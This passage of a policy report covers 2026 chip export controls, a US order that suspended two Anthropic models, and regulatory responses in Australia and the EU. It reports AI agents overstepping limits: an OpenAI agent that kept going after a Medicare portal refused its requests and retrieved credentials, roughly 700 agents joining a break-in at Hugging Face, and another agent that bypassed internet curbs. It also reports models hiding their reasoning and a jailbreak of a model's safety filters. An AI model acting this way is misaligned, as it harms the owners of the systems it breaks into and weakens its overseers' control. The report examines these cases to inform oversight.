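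Chinese progress in memory chips is a bigger concern for Washington. ChangXin Memory Technologies had 9 per cent of the market for ordinary working memory in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026), although the analysts it cites think this share may fall as the Korean companies ship their newest high-bandwidth chips. In flash memory, which stores data when the power is off, Yangtze Memory ranked third by volume with 16 per cent, and its shipments grew by about half in a year, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：长江存储 NAND 闪存比特出货量位居第三，同比增长约 50%* (2026), a Chinese technology site's account of a Counterpoint Research report. Washington had blacklisted the company in 2022. Its share of revenue is lower, at 13 per cent, because it sells few of the expensive drives that data centres use. It expects to open another factory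 in 2027 about as large as its existing ones.

Electronic design automation (EDA) software, which is used to design chips, may be the clearest case of American leverage weakening. In May 2025 Washington stopped the leading American suppliers from selling it to China, then let them resume six weeks later, in July, as part of a trade truce. *Empyrean's EDA acquisitions could give Korean chip designers cheaper tools* (Li, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Empyrean is buying firms to fill the gaps in its own range, with the aim of building a complete domestic set of tools. As the title suggests, Korean designers may also buy them.

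Some of China's push for self-sufficiency in chips would have happened without the export controls. China set up its first national chip fund in 2014 and announced its self-sufficiency target the following year, long before the controls of 2022. The controls probably changed the attitude of Chinese companies, which had preferred Nvidia's chips and TSMC's factories to domestic ones for good commercial reasons and now had to worry that their supply might stop. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much the controls sped China up, because we can't observe what it would have done without them.

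Supporters of selling China chips like the H200 argue that a customer who depends on Nvidia is easier to influence than one who depends on Huawei. Opponents reply that Beijing means to replace Nvidia in any case, so sales only give Chinese laboratories more computing power in the meantime. The rule on rented chips should provide some evidence about why Chinese companies have shown little interest in the H200. If they order it now that they can no longer rent large numbers of better chips abroad, they held back earlier because they had an alternative. If they still don't order it, either their government is holding them back or Huawei's chips are good enough for their needs.

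The United States has so far used its position in the chip supply chain mainly to stay ahead of China, and China has used rare earths to try to make it stop. American chip rules sort customers by where they are headquartered, so a Chinese company with a harmless medical model needs the same licence as one with a dangerous model, while an American company running the same dangerous model in Malaysia only has to file reports. A government could attach safety conditions to chips, and some draft treaties would use records of where chips are to check for cheating.

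## The June 2026 order that switched off two American models

Export controls on chips work slowly because they limit what a rival can train a year or two later. In June 2026 the US government applied export law to two finished AI models, and by midnight no customer anywhere could use either one. Both were Claude models made by Anthropic, a San Francisco company.

### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) rates that model above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The company therefore released Fable to the public with filters to block such work, and gave Mythos only to a small group of trusted organisations to help them defend computer systems.

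Within three days, researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way round some of Fable's filters, and the government had heard about it. Accounts of what happened next differ. According to David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser quoted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* repeats an unnamed White House official's claim that the government turned to export controls only after hours of "begging them" to cooperate. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that officials had given the company only spoken evidence of a narrow weakness, which exposed no capabilities that other public models lacked.

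At 5.21 p.m. in Washington on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required the company to get a licence before transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reason for the order. The Atlantic Council reports that Anthropic may have had as little as ninety minutes to comply. The company had no quick way to tell which users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone and left its older models running.

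The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein pointed out that barring them from the model could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

Two weeks of almost daily talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and agencies, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees, but Fable stayed off. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time". He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable's users got it back on 1 July. Mythos remained limited to approved organisations.

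Anthropic had made concessions in the meantime. It trained a stricter filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. It also promised government testers early access to its most capable new models and some of its computing power. It is unclear which of these satisfied the government. According to CyberScoop, Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", although no American statute requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model.

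OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, released its new model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June. At the government's request, it at first limited the release to a short list of partners whose names it had shared with the government. For a few weeks, a letter to one company and a request to another had given Washington something close to a licensing system, which Congress had never voted on.

### An unusual use of export law

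Lutnick had sent what export lawyers call an "is-informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security normally publishes rules that apply to every exporter, but an is-informed letter lets it privately tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement applies immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the Commerce Department has fairly regularly used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, often as a first step towards a public rule. The letter to Anthropic was broader than those and covered every foreigner in the world.

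The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the bureau require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The regulation might justify keeping the models from people with ties to those services, but it is hard to see how it justifies a ban on Canadians.

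A deeper legal question is whether someone who uses a model remotely receives an export at all. The model stays on the company's servers; the user sends a question and gets an answer. If an engineer in Texas shows controlled technology to an Iranian colleague, American law treats that as a "deemed export" to Iran. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the law requires a "release" of the technology itself, such as its source code, and that a Fable user sees neither the code nor the weights. The bureau's earlier advice on remote use and the remote access bill that the House of Representatives passed in January 2026 support this reading, as they later did for rented chips.

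The government's best reply may be that enough of a model's answers amount to a transfer of the technology, because a rival can put a huge number of questions to the model and train its own model on the answers. This is called distillation, and Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing it. The Harvard essay counters that engineers can laboriously reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version that runs on a customer's computer, yet the rules do not count giving a foreigner that version as a deemed export.

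Rozenshtein considers another theory, that some of the model's answers are themselves controlled technology because they contain information needed to build things such as cyberattack tools. This theory seems stronger, but it would cover only the dangerous answers. To ban every answer, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous ones from the rest, which was the point the two sides disputed.

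Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The Biden administration had written a rule covering model weights, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, thought Lutnick's letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot users, according to Gizmodo. Anthropic complied anyway, as it had just filed to sell shares to the public and was unlikely to risk prosecution over the meaning of "release".

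### What review there was

Anthropic could apply for a licence through the bureau's website, but the department that had issued the order would decide the application, under criteria it had not published. There was also little prospect of an ordinary lawsuit. Americans who object to a federal agency's decision usually rely on a general statute that requires agencies to consult the public and lets courts overturn arbitrary decisions. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts export controls from most of that statute, including the part on judicial review. A challenger therefore has to make a narrower case, for example that the department exceeded the powers Congress gave it.

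Legion LegalTech, an American maker of litigation software with programmers in Canada, challenged the order in a federal court in Washington on 23 June. It had lost access to Fable along with everyone else. The company dropped the case once access returned, so no judge ruled on whether the order was lawful. One of its lawyers, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

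Congress learned about the order from the press. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether he had followed the consultation process that the export statute prescribes for emerging technologies, whether the department had tested other models against the same standard, and who would decide when to restore access. They wanted answers by 26 June, the day he began to ease the order.

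### A border drawn around people

In the Yahoo case of 2000, the French court relied on software that could estimate where a website's visitors were, but Lutnick's order depended on their citizenship or immigration status. Export law treats citizens and lawful permanent residents as American and almost everyone else as foreign, and an internet address or a credit card does not show which group a user belongs to. For example, the order barred a German in Ohio on a student visa but not a German there with a green card.

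Many requests to a model also come from software rather than directly from a person. Greenberg Traurig describes companies whose sales platforms, coding tools and autonomous agents send requests automatically, sometimes switching to the newest version without anyone deciding to. To obey the order precisely, Anthropic would have needed to know the immigration status of its customers' employees and contractors. Banks check identity papers when a customer opens an account, whereas Anthropic had one evening to check hundreds of millions of people.

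When Lutnick eased the order on 26 June, he gave access to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. A list of 100 employers is much easier to enforce than a test of nationality, but it excludes anyone the US government doesn't know about.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints. The June order is a partial counterexample, because a model that runs only on its developer's servers does have a chokepoint, and the government used it successfully. But the government could not cut off foreigners alone. The order also deprived American hospitals and security teams of the models, whereas the 2020 export bans on medical goods at least kept supplies at home.

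### Reactions abroad and at home

The European Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Tom Tugendhat, a British member of parliament, said that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight, in the middle of vital research. The British government had helped test Fable's filters before the launch, but the order did not exempt it. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that European officials and other allies were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington.

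In France, Jordan Bardella and Bruno Retailleau, who both lead right-wing parties, called the order a wake-up call and urged Europeans to support companies such as Mistral AI, the Paris developer. But no government is known to have changed its AI plans because of the order. Neither politician was in the French government, and Washington restored access to Fable before a ministry would have had time to draft a budget. A European model that ran on American chips would still have depended on the United States. The order did give supporters of sovereign AI a concrete example of a supplier's government cutting off friendly countries.

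Much of the criticism at home concerned the administration's motives. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company tried to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance from a Pentagon contract, and the Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump official, who could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. He found it absurd that a government willing to sell China advanced chips would stop Britain from using a chatbot. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, feared that Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories would go home.

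More than 80 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to reconsider. AI Village, one of the groups that helped draft the letter, accepted in *On Fable and Export Controls* that states have a right to regulate their companies, but objected to how the government had done it in this case. Others blamed Anthropic, which had promoted Mythos as too dangerous for general release. Peter Girnus, a security researcher quoted by Kahn, wrote that if a company makes its product sound like a weapon in every announcement, it should expect some government to believe it eventually.

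The government had a reasonable case for acting. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two standards the government might have applied. Under an incremental-risk standard, officials restrict a model only if it lets an adversary do something that no available tool already allows. Anthropic's defence relied on this standard, and its tests found that weaker models, one of them Chinese, could reproduce everything in Amazon's report. Under a capability standard, a dangerous ability is enough by itself to justify restricting a model. Hoefer thinks critics dismiss this standard too easily, because nobody can take a capability back once it has spread, and a government that waits for proof may act too late. The standard is also easier to apply, since officials do not need to know what every other model can do. But nearly every leading model has some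 worrying ability, so the government could use this standard against almost any company. It never announced which standard it was using.

### Power without a hearing

In June one government got a leading developer to shut down its best model within hours by sending a letter, although Bremmer and Suleyman had argued that governments are too slow and too ignorant to control AI companies. The government relied on a tip from another company for its technical knowledge. No world body could have done this. The United Nations, for example, cannot withhold licences from a Californian company or prosecute it.

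This power depends on conditions that do not always hold. Anthropic was in the United States, wanted to stay there, and had not published the models' weights. If it had published them, as some developers do, copies would have kept running everywhere. Lutnick could not have expected the maker of the Chinese model in Anthropic's tests to obey such a letter.

The Atlantic Council thinks the government could act quickly and still explain its decisions. It wants the Commerce Department to publish its criteria for restricting a model, and Congress to require a written finding of broad, continuing harm, sent to its committees within 48 hours. Emergency orders would lapse after thirty days unless officials renewed them with new evidence, and companies could appeal. The June order would have ended before the thirty-day limit, so the finding and the appeal would have mattered most. Both would put pressure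 on an administration that was acting only out of dislike for a company.

All of these safeguards would answer to Congress, American courts and American companies. The British hospitals Tugendhat spoke of would still have had no vote on the order, and nobody in Washington would have been obliged to hear them. The British government could have protested, as the European Commission did, or told the hospitals to buy from someone else.

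## The 2026 breaches by AI agents and who could respond to them

On 18 June 2026, while Lutnick's order kept Anthropic's two models offline, an AI agent that OpenAI was running in internal training and evaluation opened non-public files on an Australian government website. An agent is a model that works through a multi-step task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. This agent's task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions, according to the company statement quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The agent went to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and continued after the portal refused some of its requests.

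A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Australia PM Albanese says OpenAI agent breached government website in June*, calls this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The harm was slight. OpenAI says it has found no sign that the model opened anyone's medical records, and Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Australia is a rich country and a close ally of the United States, and OpenAI has apologised. A poorer country facing a worse accident could hardly expect faster answers than Australia got.

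### Ninety-seven days from breach to announcement

On 23 November the Australian government published almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach, after a senator asked for them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them into a timeline. The agent got into the portal between four and five in the morning on 19 June, Australian time, when it was still 18 June in California, so accounts give two dates.

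OpenAI did not notice the Medicare breach for weeks. It found the breach only because another one, at the company Hugging Face in July, had led it to review what it described as billions of training and evaluation runs. Its security team had written up the Medicare incident by 12 August, but the company told no one in Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September and heard nothing about the breach. OpenAI later said that Altman did not know about it, although others in the company did.

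OpenAI's email about the breach reached Services Australia at 2.42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September. The agency checked the inbox once a day and opened the email on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours later. Its cybersecurity team began testing the claim on Monday and confirmed the weakness on Tuesday 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's own AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post relaying the Guardian's reporting, says the agency first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, although the email had offered a briefing. Government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they did. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced it from New York on 24 September, Australian time.

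OpenAI took about 54 of the 97 days to notice and record the breach and another 29 to tell Services Australia, and the government then took 14 to tell the public. Australia already gives companies 72 hours to disclose that someone has broken into their systems. The same limit on companies whose agents break into someone else's systems would have cut the 29 days to three. It would not have shortened the first 54 days, because a reporting deadline starts only when the company knows about the breach. On its own, such a deadline even favours companies that don't look very hard. A useful law would therefore also have to make developers monitor what their agents do during training.

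Since the Chernobyl accident, a treaty has obliged states to warn one another of nuclear accidents, but no similar treaty covers AI. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced on 25 September was only for the two of them.

### What Australia could do

Albanese set up a taskforce to consider whether anyone had committed a crime and whether to bring in the police. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber defence agency, joined a forensic investigation. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said that Australia would prosecute a person who had done the same. But computer-crime law mostly covers people who mean to break in, and OpenAI says it never intended this. A prosecutor would have to show criminal intent at the company, which had asked its agent for a statistic.

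Australia's Parliament already had several inquiries into AI under way. AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026) reports that the head of a Senate inquiry wrote to Altman and to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asking them to appear in person. A parliament can compel witnesses who are in the country, but it can only invite people overseas. OpenAI sent Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, to a hearing in Sydney on 6 October, and Anthropic sent its regional head of policy and its head of safeguards.

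Both companies told that hearing that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents. They acknowledged that it was currently up to them whether to notify anyone. Kwon said that OpenAI had been trying to invent a standard as it went along, and that society's representatives should decide more "so we are not making all these decisions", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. He may have been sincere, but the companies also had practical reasons to support a reporting law. It would be a small burden on them and would bind their rivals too, and both companies were waiting for Australian permits.

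Those permits were for data centres. OpenAI planned a 612-megawatt site in Sydney with the Australian firm NextDC, and Anthropic had a local partner for a 2.16-gigawatt site in Queensland. Neither project had clearance when the breach became public. The Sydney project needed approval from New South Wales. OpenAI's agents had visited the websites of three other public bodies, including that state's crime statistics bureau. The Queensland project needed approval from the state and from the federal board that reviews foreign investment. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) quotes several experts who expected the breach to count against the companies.

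Refusing a permit would hurt the companies, which want the computing power, but they could build elsewhere, and Australia would lose part of a building programme that economists put at A$150 billion by 2030. The government would gain more by using permits to bargain. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the joint parliamentary committee on AI took this approach in a letter to Albanese on 12 October. The committee asked the government to let companies train new models in Australia only if security agencies got early access to them. This condition would not have covered the agent that opened the Medicare files unless OpenAI had trained it in Australia, where its data centre did not yet exist.

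### What it could not do

Australia had no right to examine the model. OpenAI describes it as an experimental system for internal use only, without the full safeguards of its public products. Rules about which AI products may be sold in Australia would not have applied to it, because it was not for sale.

The investigators had their own server's records but relied on OpenAI for everything else, and its account changed. The email of 10 September said the company's review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (passwords or keys). OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, was fuller, and the company's description of the breach now listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI may simply have learned more in the meantime. Australian ministers had a similar difficulty with the other three sites. Marles said the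 agents' activity there appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information. A few days later, OpenAI said it was unclear how much of the information its agents had taken from the Victorian health department should have been accessible.

Australia also could not have stopped the training run. OpenAI says it has since added monitoring that lets its staff halt training if a model accesses the internet in ways it should not. This is probably the most useful change so far, but it still leaves the decision to OpenAI.

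Britain has one of the world's best teams for testing AI models, but its legal position is much the same. The Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports a House of Commons committee's finding that Britain lacks statutory powers to get access to models or halt unsafe development, and that its AI Security Institute depends on the companies' cooperation. The institute's expertise gives companies a reason to grant it access, but they are not required to.

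### Objections from Washington

Australia had already annoyed the Trump administration by barring under-16s from social media and charging platforms that carry Australian news. Washington had called Australia's plans to make platforms responsible for users' safety "censorship". Any new law on AI companies would mostly affect American firms, so the Australian government had to expect a complaint and perhaps retaliation. Henry Fraser, a technology lawyer at Queensland University of Technology, told Reuters that ministers either did not expect a backlash or had decided that voters' worries mattered more.

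The government acted as if he were right, and on 10 November it announced "Australian AI Standards". These would require leading AI companies operating in the country to accept independent evaluation of their models and report incidents promptly, and a new regulator would enforce them. The government plans to legislate in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic had just told parliament that they wanted a reporting rule, which probably made it harder for Washington to object to that part. Independent evaluation may be more contentious, and Washington has not yet had a bill to react to.

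The committee published its final report, with 46 recommendations, by 24 November, ahead of its 30 November deadline. *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman, explains how the safeguards might work. Evaluators would work inside a laboratory with "employee-like access" to its systems. A company that trains its models abroad could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes, so Australia would not have to send inspectors to California. Companies would have to report possible unauthorised activity by their agents. Regulators could not use these reports as grounds for penalties, though they could still investigate separately. Giving up some punishment to get franker reports is sensible when nobody else would know about the breach.

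The committee also recorded evidence that foreign export controls, even those of a close ally, can cut off Australia's access to models and chips. It wants Australia to build up its own capability, partly by adapting models whose weights are public. None of the recommendations is binding, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*.

### When the home state is also the affected state

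OpenAI searched its records because its agents had attacked another American company, Hugging Face, which is based in New York and hosts models and data for AI developers. The agents broke in between 11 and 13 July during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its agents had probably done it. On 26 August OpenAI published its findings, alongside reports by METR and Redwood, two organisations that study dangerous behaviour in AI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Members of a Senate subcommittee wrote to Altman with questions on 9 September, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*. OpenAI's email reached Canberra while it was still 9 September in Washington,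 though the two events may be unconnected.

Here the victim and the developer were under the same government, but it still responded slowly. Senators asked their questions eight weeks after the attack. By September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, was investigating the leading laboratories, but Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. In June the Commerce Department had taken only a few days to shut down Anthropic's models over a weakness in a filter. No comparable order to OpenAI is publicly known, although its agents had broken into a real company.

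Congress may press harder in 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November and from 3 January will be able to issue subpoenas, which compel people to hand over documents or testify (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Australia's Senate has no equivalent power over Altman. But foreign victims would depend on American politicians to ask about them, and those politicians answer to American voters.

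### Companies that slow themselves down

The companies took the fastest and most drastic measures of the summer. In August OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until the 28th. Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, after another agent had exceeded its permitted limits, OpenAI said it would pause nearly all other work in which its most capable models used tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also cancelled the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had failed the company's safety standards in testing, as The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* reports. Anthropic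 says it has delayed the start of training for a recent model to strengthen safety, according to the Hungarian news report *Saját fejlesztőik is aggódnak az új AI-modellek miatt* (Portfolio, 2026).

No government stopped a training run in this period, so these pauses had some value. But each company chose when and how much to stop and when to restart, and outsiders had little means of checking. A company that pauses alone also gives its rivals time to catch up.

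Amodei tried to deal with this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each laboratory, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments then cooperate worldwide. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators regardless of what the others did. Altman promised to match it, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that companies did not need to slow down together. Coordination would probably need a government's help even if every company wanted it, because American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce.

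On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), each company is to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

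### Who can hold a company to its word

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator thezvi argues that the assessors are well chosen and that OpenAI hired them voluntarily, but that they get less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge, so the accord may have given the company an easier promise to keep.

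Apollo's terms with OpenAI show how much independence a contract can secure. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it in some other way. A bank examiner would not need to negotiate such terms, because his authority comes from the law, while Apollo's access depends on the contract. If OpenAI declined to renew it after four months, Apollo could publish a complaint but would have to leave.

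Employees know more about their companies' models than any visiting assessor. On 24 November Axios reported, from more than two dozen sources, that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing over whether to release their next models, or even to train more. Some sources said that models used internally had hidden how they reached their answers, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. The sources were anonymous, and Portfolio notes that the report gave no measurements that would let an outsider judge whether control was getting worse. *A Right to Warn*, an open letter published in June 2024 by current and former employees of leading laboratories, said that confidentiality agreements and fear of retaliation kept staff from speaking. Without legal protection for staff who speak openly, the public gets warnings that are too serious to ignore but that it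 has no way to check.

The FTC comes closest to being an enforcer, because it can treat a broken public promise as consumer deception. It fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 for breaking an earlier settlement over its privacy promises. But the FTC would find it easier to act on a specific pledge to customers than on a chief executive's statement that he agrees with a rival's essay, so a company takes on more risk the more precisely it words its promises. The FTC is also part of the companies' home government, so foreign governments can complain to it but cannot direct it.

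The cases of 2026 allow a rough comparison of the three.

| | Speed | Information | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company (OpenAI) | Can stop a training run at once, but took about eight weeks to notice the Medicare breach and four more to report it | Has the model, the logs and the staff | Complete over its own models, none over its rivals' |
| The affected state (Australia) | Took two weeks from the email to a public statement; plans to legislate in 2027 | Has its own server's records and whatever the company tells it | Can refuse permits, set terms for doing business in the country and prosecute; cannot enter the laboratory |
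| The home state (United States) | Shut down two models within days in June; took eight weeks to send OpenAI questions about Hugging Face | Has no general system that makes companies report dangerous behaviour, but can demand documents | Can search, subpoena, prosecute and restrict exports; has relied mostly on letters and a voluntary accord |

The company could act fastest and had the most information, but it was also at fault and could decide what the others knew. The home state had the most power of the three. It used that power in June, when the threat was to national security, but only sparingly when its own companies' agents broke into other people's systems. Australia had the strongest reason to act but could do the least about the model itself.

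Australia's proposed standards are meant to change this by regulating companies that do business in the country, whatever models they run elsewhere. A company that wanted Australian customers or data centres would have to let evaluators see its internal systems as well as its products. As with Yahoo in France, this could work on OpenAI and Anthropic, which both want to build in Australia. It could not work on a developer with no business there, even though that developer's agents could reach an Australian server just as easily.

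## The European Union and the United Nations as larger units

Australia bargains with OpenAI for about 28 million people, while the European Union bargains for 27 countries and some 450 million people. The Union can do this because its members agreed by treaty to let common institutions make law in certain fields, including the rules for goods and services sold across the Union, and to obey those laws even after voting against them. The 193 members of the United Nations have given it no such power over AI. Its General Assembly can debate a subject, appoint experts and make recommendations, which any government may ignore. Comparing the two helps to distinguish the benefits of a larger unit's size from the benefits of the powers its members hand over.

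### How an EU rule reaches a foreign developer

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 as a regulation, which binds companies directly without each national parliament passing its own version. It covers any company that offers an AI model in the EU, wherever the company has its offices or trained the model. The EU's power over a developer in California or Hangzhou starts with access to its market, and a developer who objects to the rules can stay out. A developer based outside the EU that wants European customers must usually appoint a representative inside it, who keeps a copy of the paperwork and must give it to officials on request.

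The next set of duties applies to providers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and on which other companies build products. Every provider must document its model, tell those companies what they need to know, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. Makers of the most advanced models must also test them for dangers, reduce those dangers, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission, the EU's executive, counts chemical, biological and nuclear harm, cyberattacks and loss of control among the dangers, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

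The Commission's AI Office has been responsible for enforcing these duties since 2 August 2026. The Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order the company to correct any problems it finds. If that fails, the Commission can restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. It can also fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with an annual turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

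National authorities supervise most other AI systems, such as a small firm's software for sorting job applicants. The AI Office supervises systems that a developer builds on its own model, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, so it oversees ChatGPT. This division assigns scarce experts to the few companies that need them. It also leaves much of the enforcement to national governments, many of which missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities.

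The Act's reach into laboratories is less certain. In *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, Stan (2026) says the Commission can evaluate models before release. But the Act exempts research, testing and development on models not yet on the market, and it excludes military uses. The agent that opened the Medicare files was an experimental model for OpenAI's internal use. If it had broken into a Danish health portal instead, the Commission might have had to argue for its right to examine the model.

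### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. One set of requests asked developers about the security of their models, independent testing and monitoring after release. The Commission has not named these developers, but some of them make the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the Office.

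Mondaq calls these requests legally binding, though their heading was "Simple request for information". For general-purpose models, the Act allows a fine for failing to reply as well as for answering falsely, so the requests are not optional. For some AI systems, EU law lets a company leave a simple request unanswered as long as it does not answer falsely. If the answers are poor, the Office can carry out its own evaluation. Britain's AI Security Institute has to ask the companies for access and cannot make a comparable threat.

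On 11 September a journalist asked the Commission about the break-ins by OpenAI's agents, and its spokesman Regnier replied that it could "in extreme cases" restrict, withdraw or recall models. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with actual incidents. No recall, restriction or fine under the model rules is publicly known.

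Four months is too short a time to call the Commission timid. Under a related law on online platforms, it opened an investigation of X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, of €120 million, two years later. In January 2026 it opened another investigation, into sexual images made with Grok. Much of the delay comes from the rights of companies under investigation, which can see the case against them, reply, and ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel a fine. Anthropic did not have these rights in June, when the American order gave it a few hours.

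The Office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, and a panel of 60 independent experts advises it. An engineer in San Francisco who thinks a model is unsafe can therefore write to a regulator with power over the product, though European protection against dismissal would be of little use to her in California.

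### Competition and the omnibus

Shortly before enforcement started, the EU postponed a large part of the same law. An amending act, the AI Omnibus, delayed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems inside regulated products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028, a year longer than before. The Omnibus also tightened the Act by banning, from December 2026, systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

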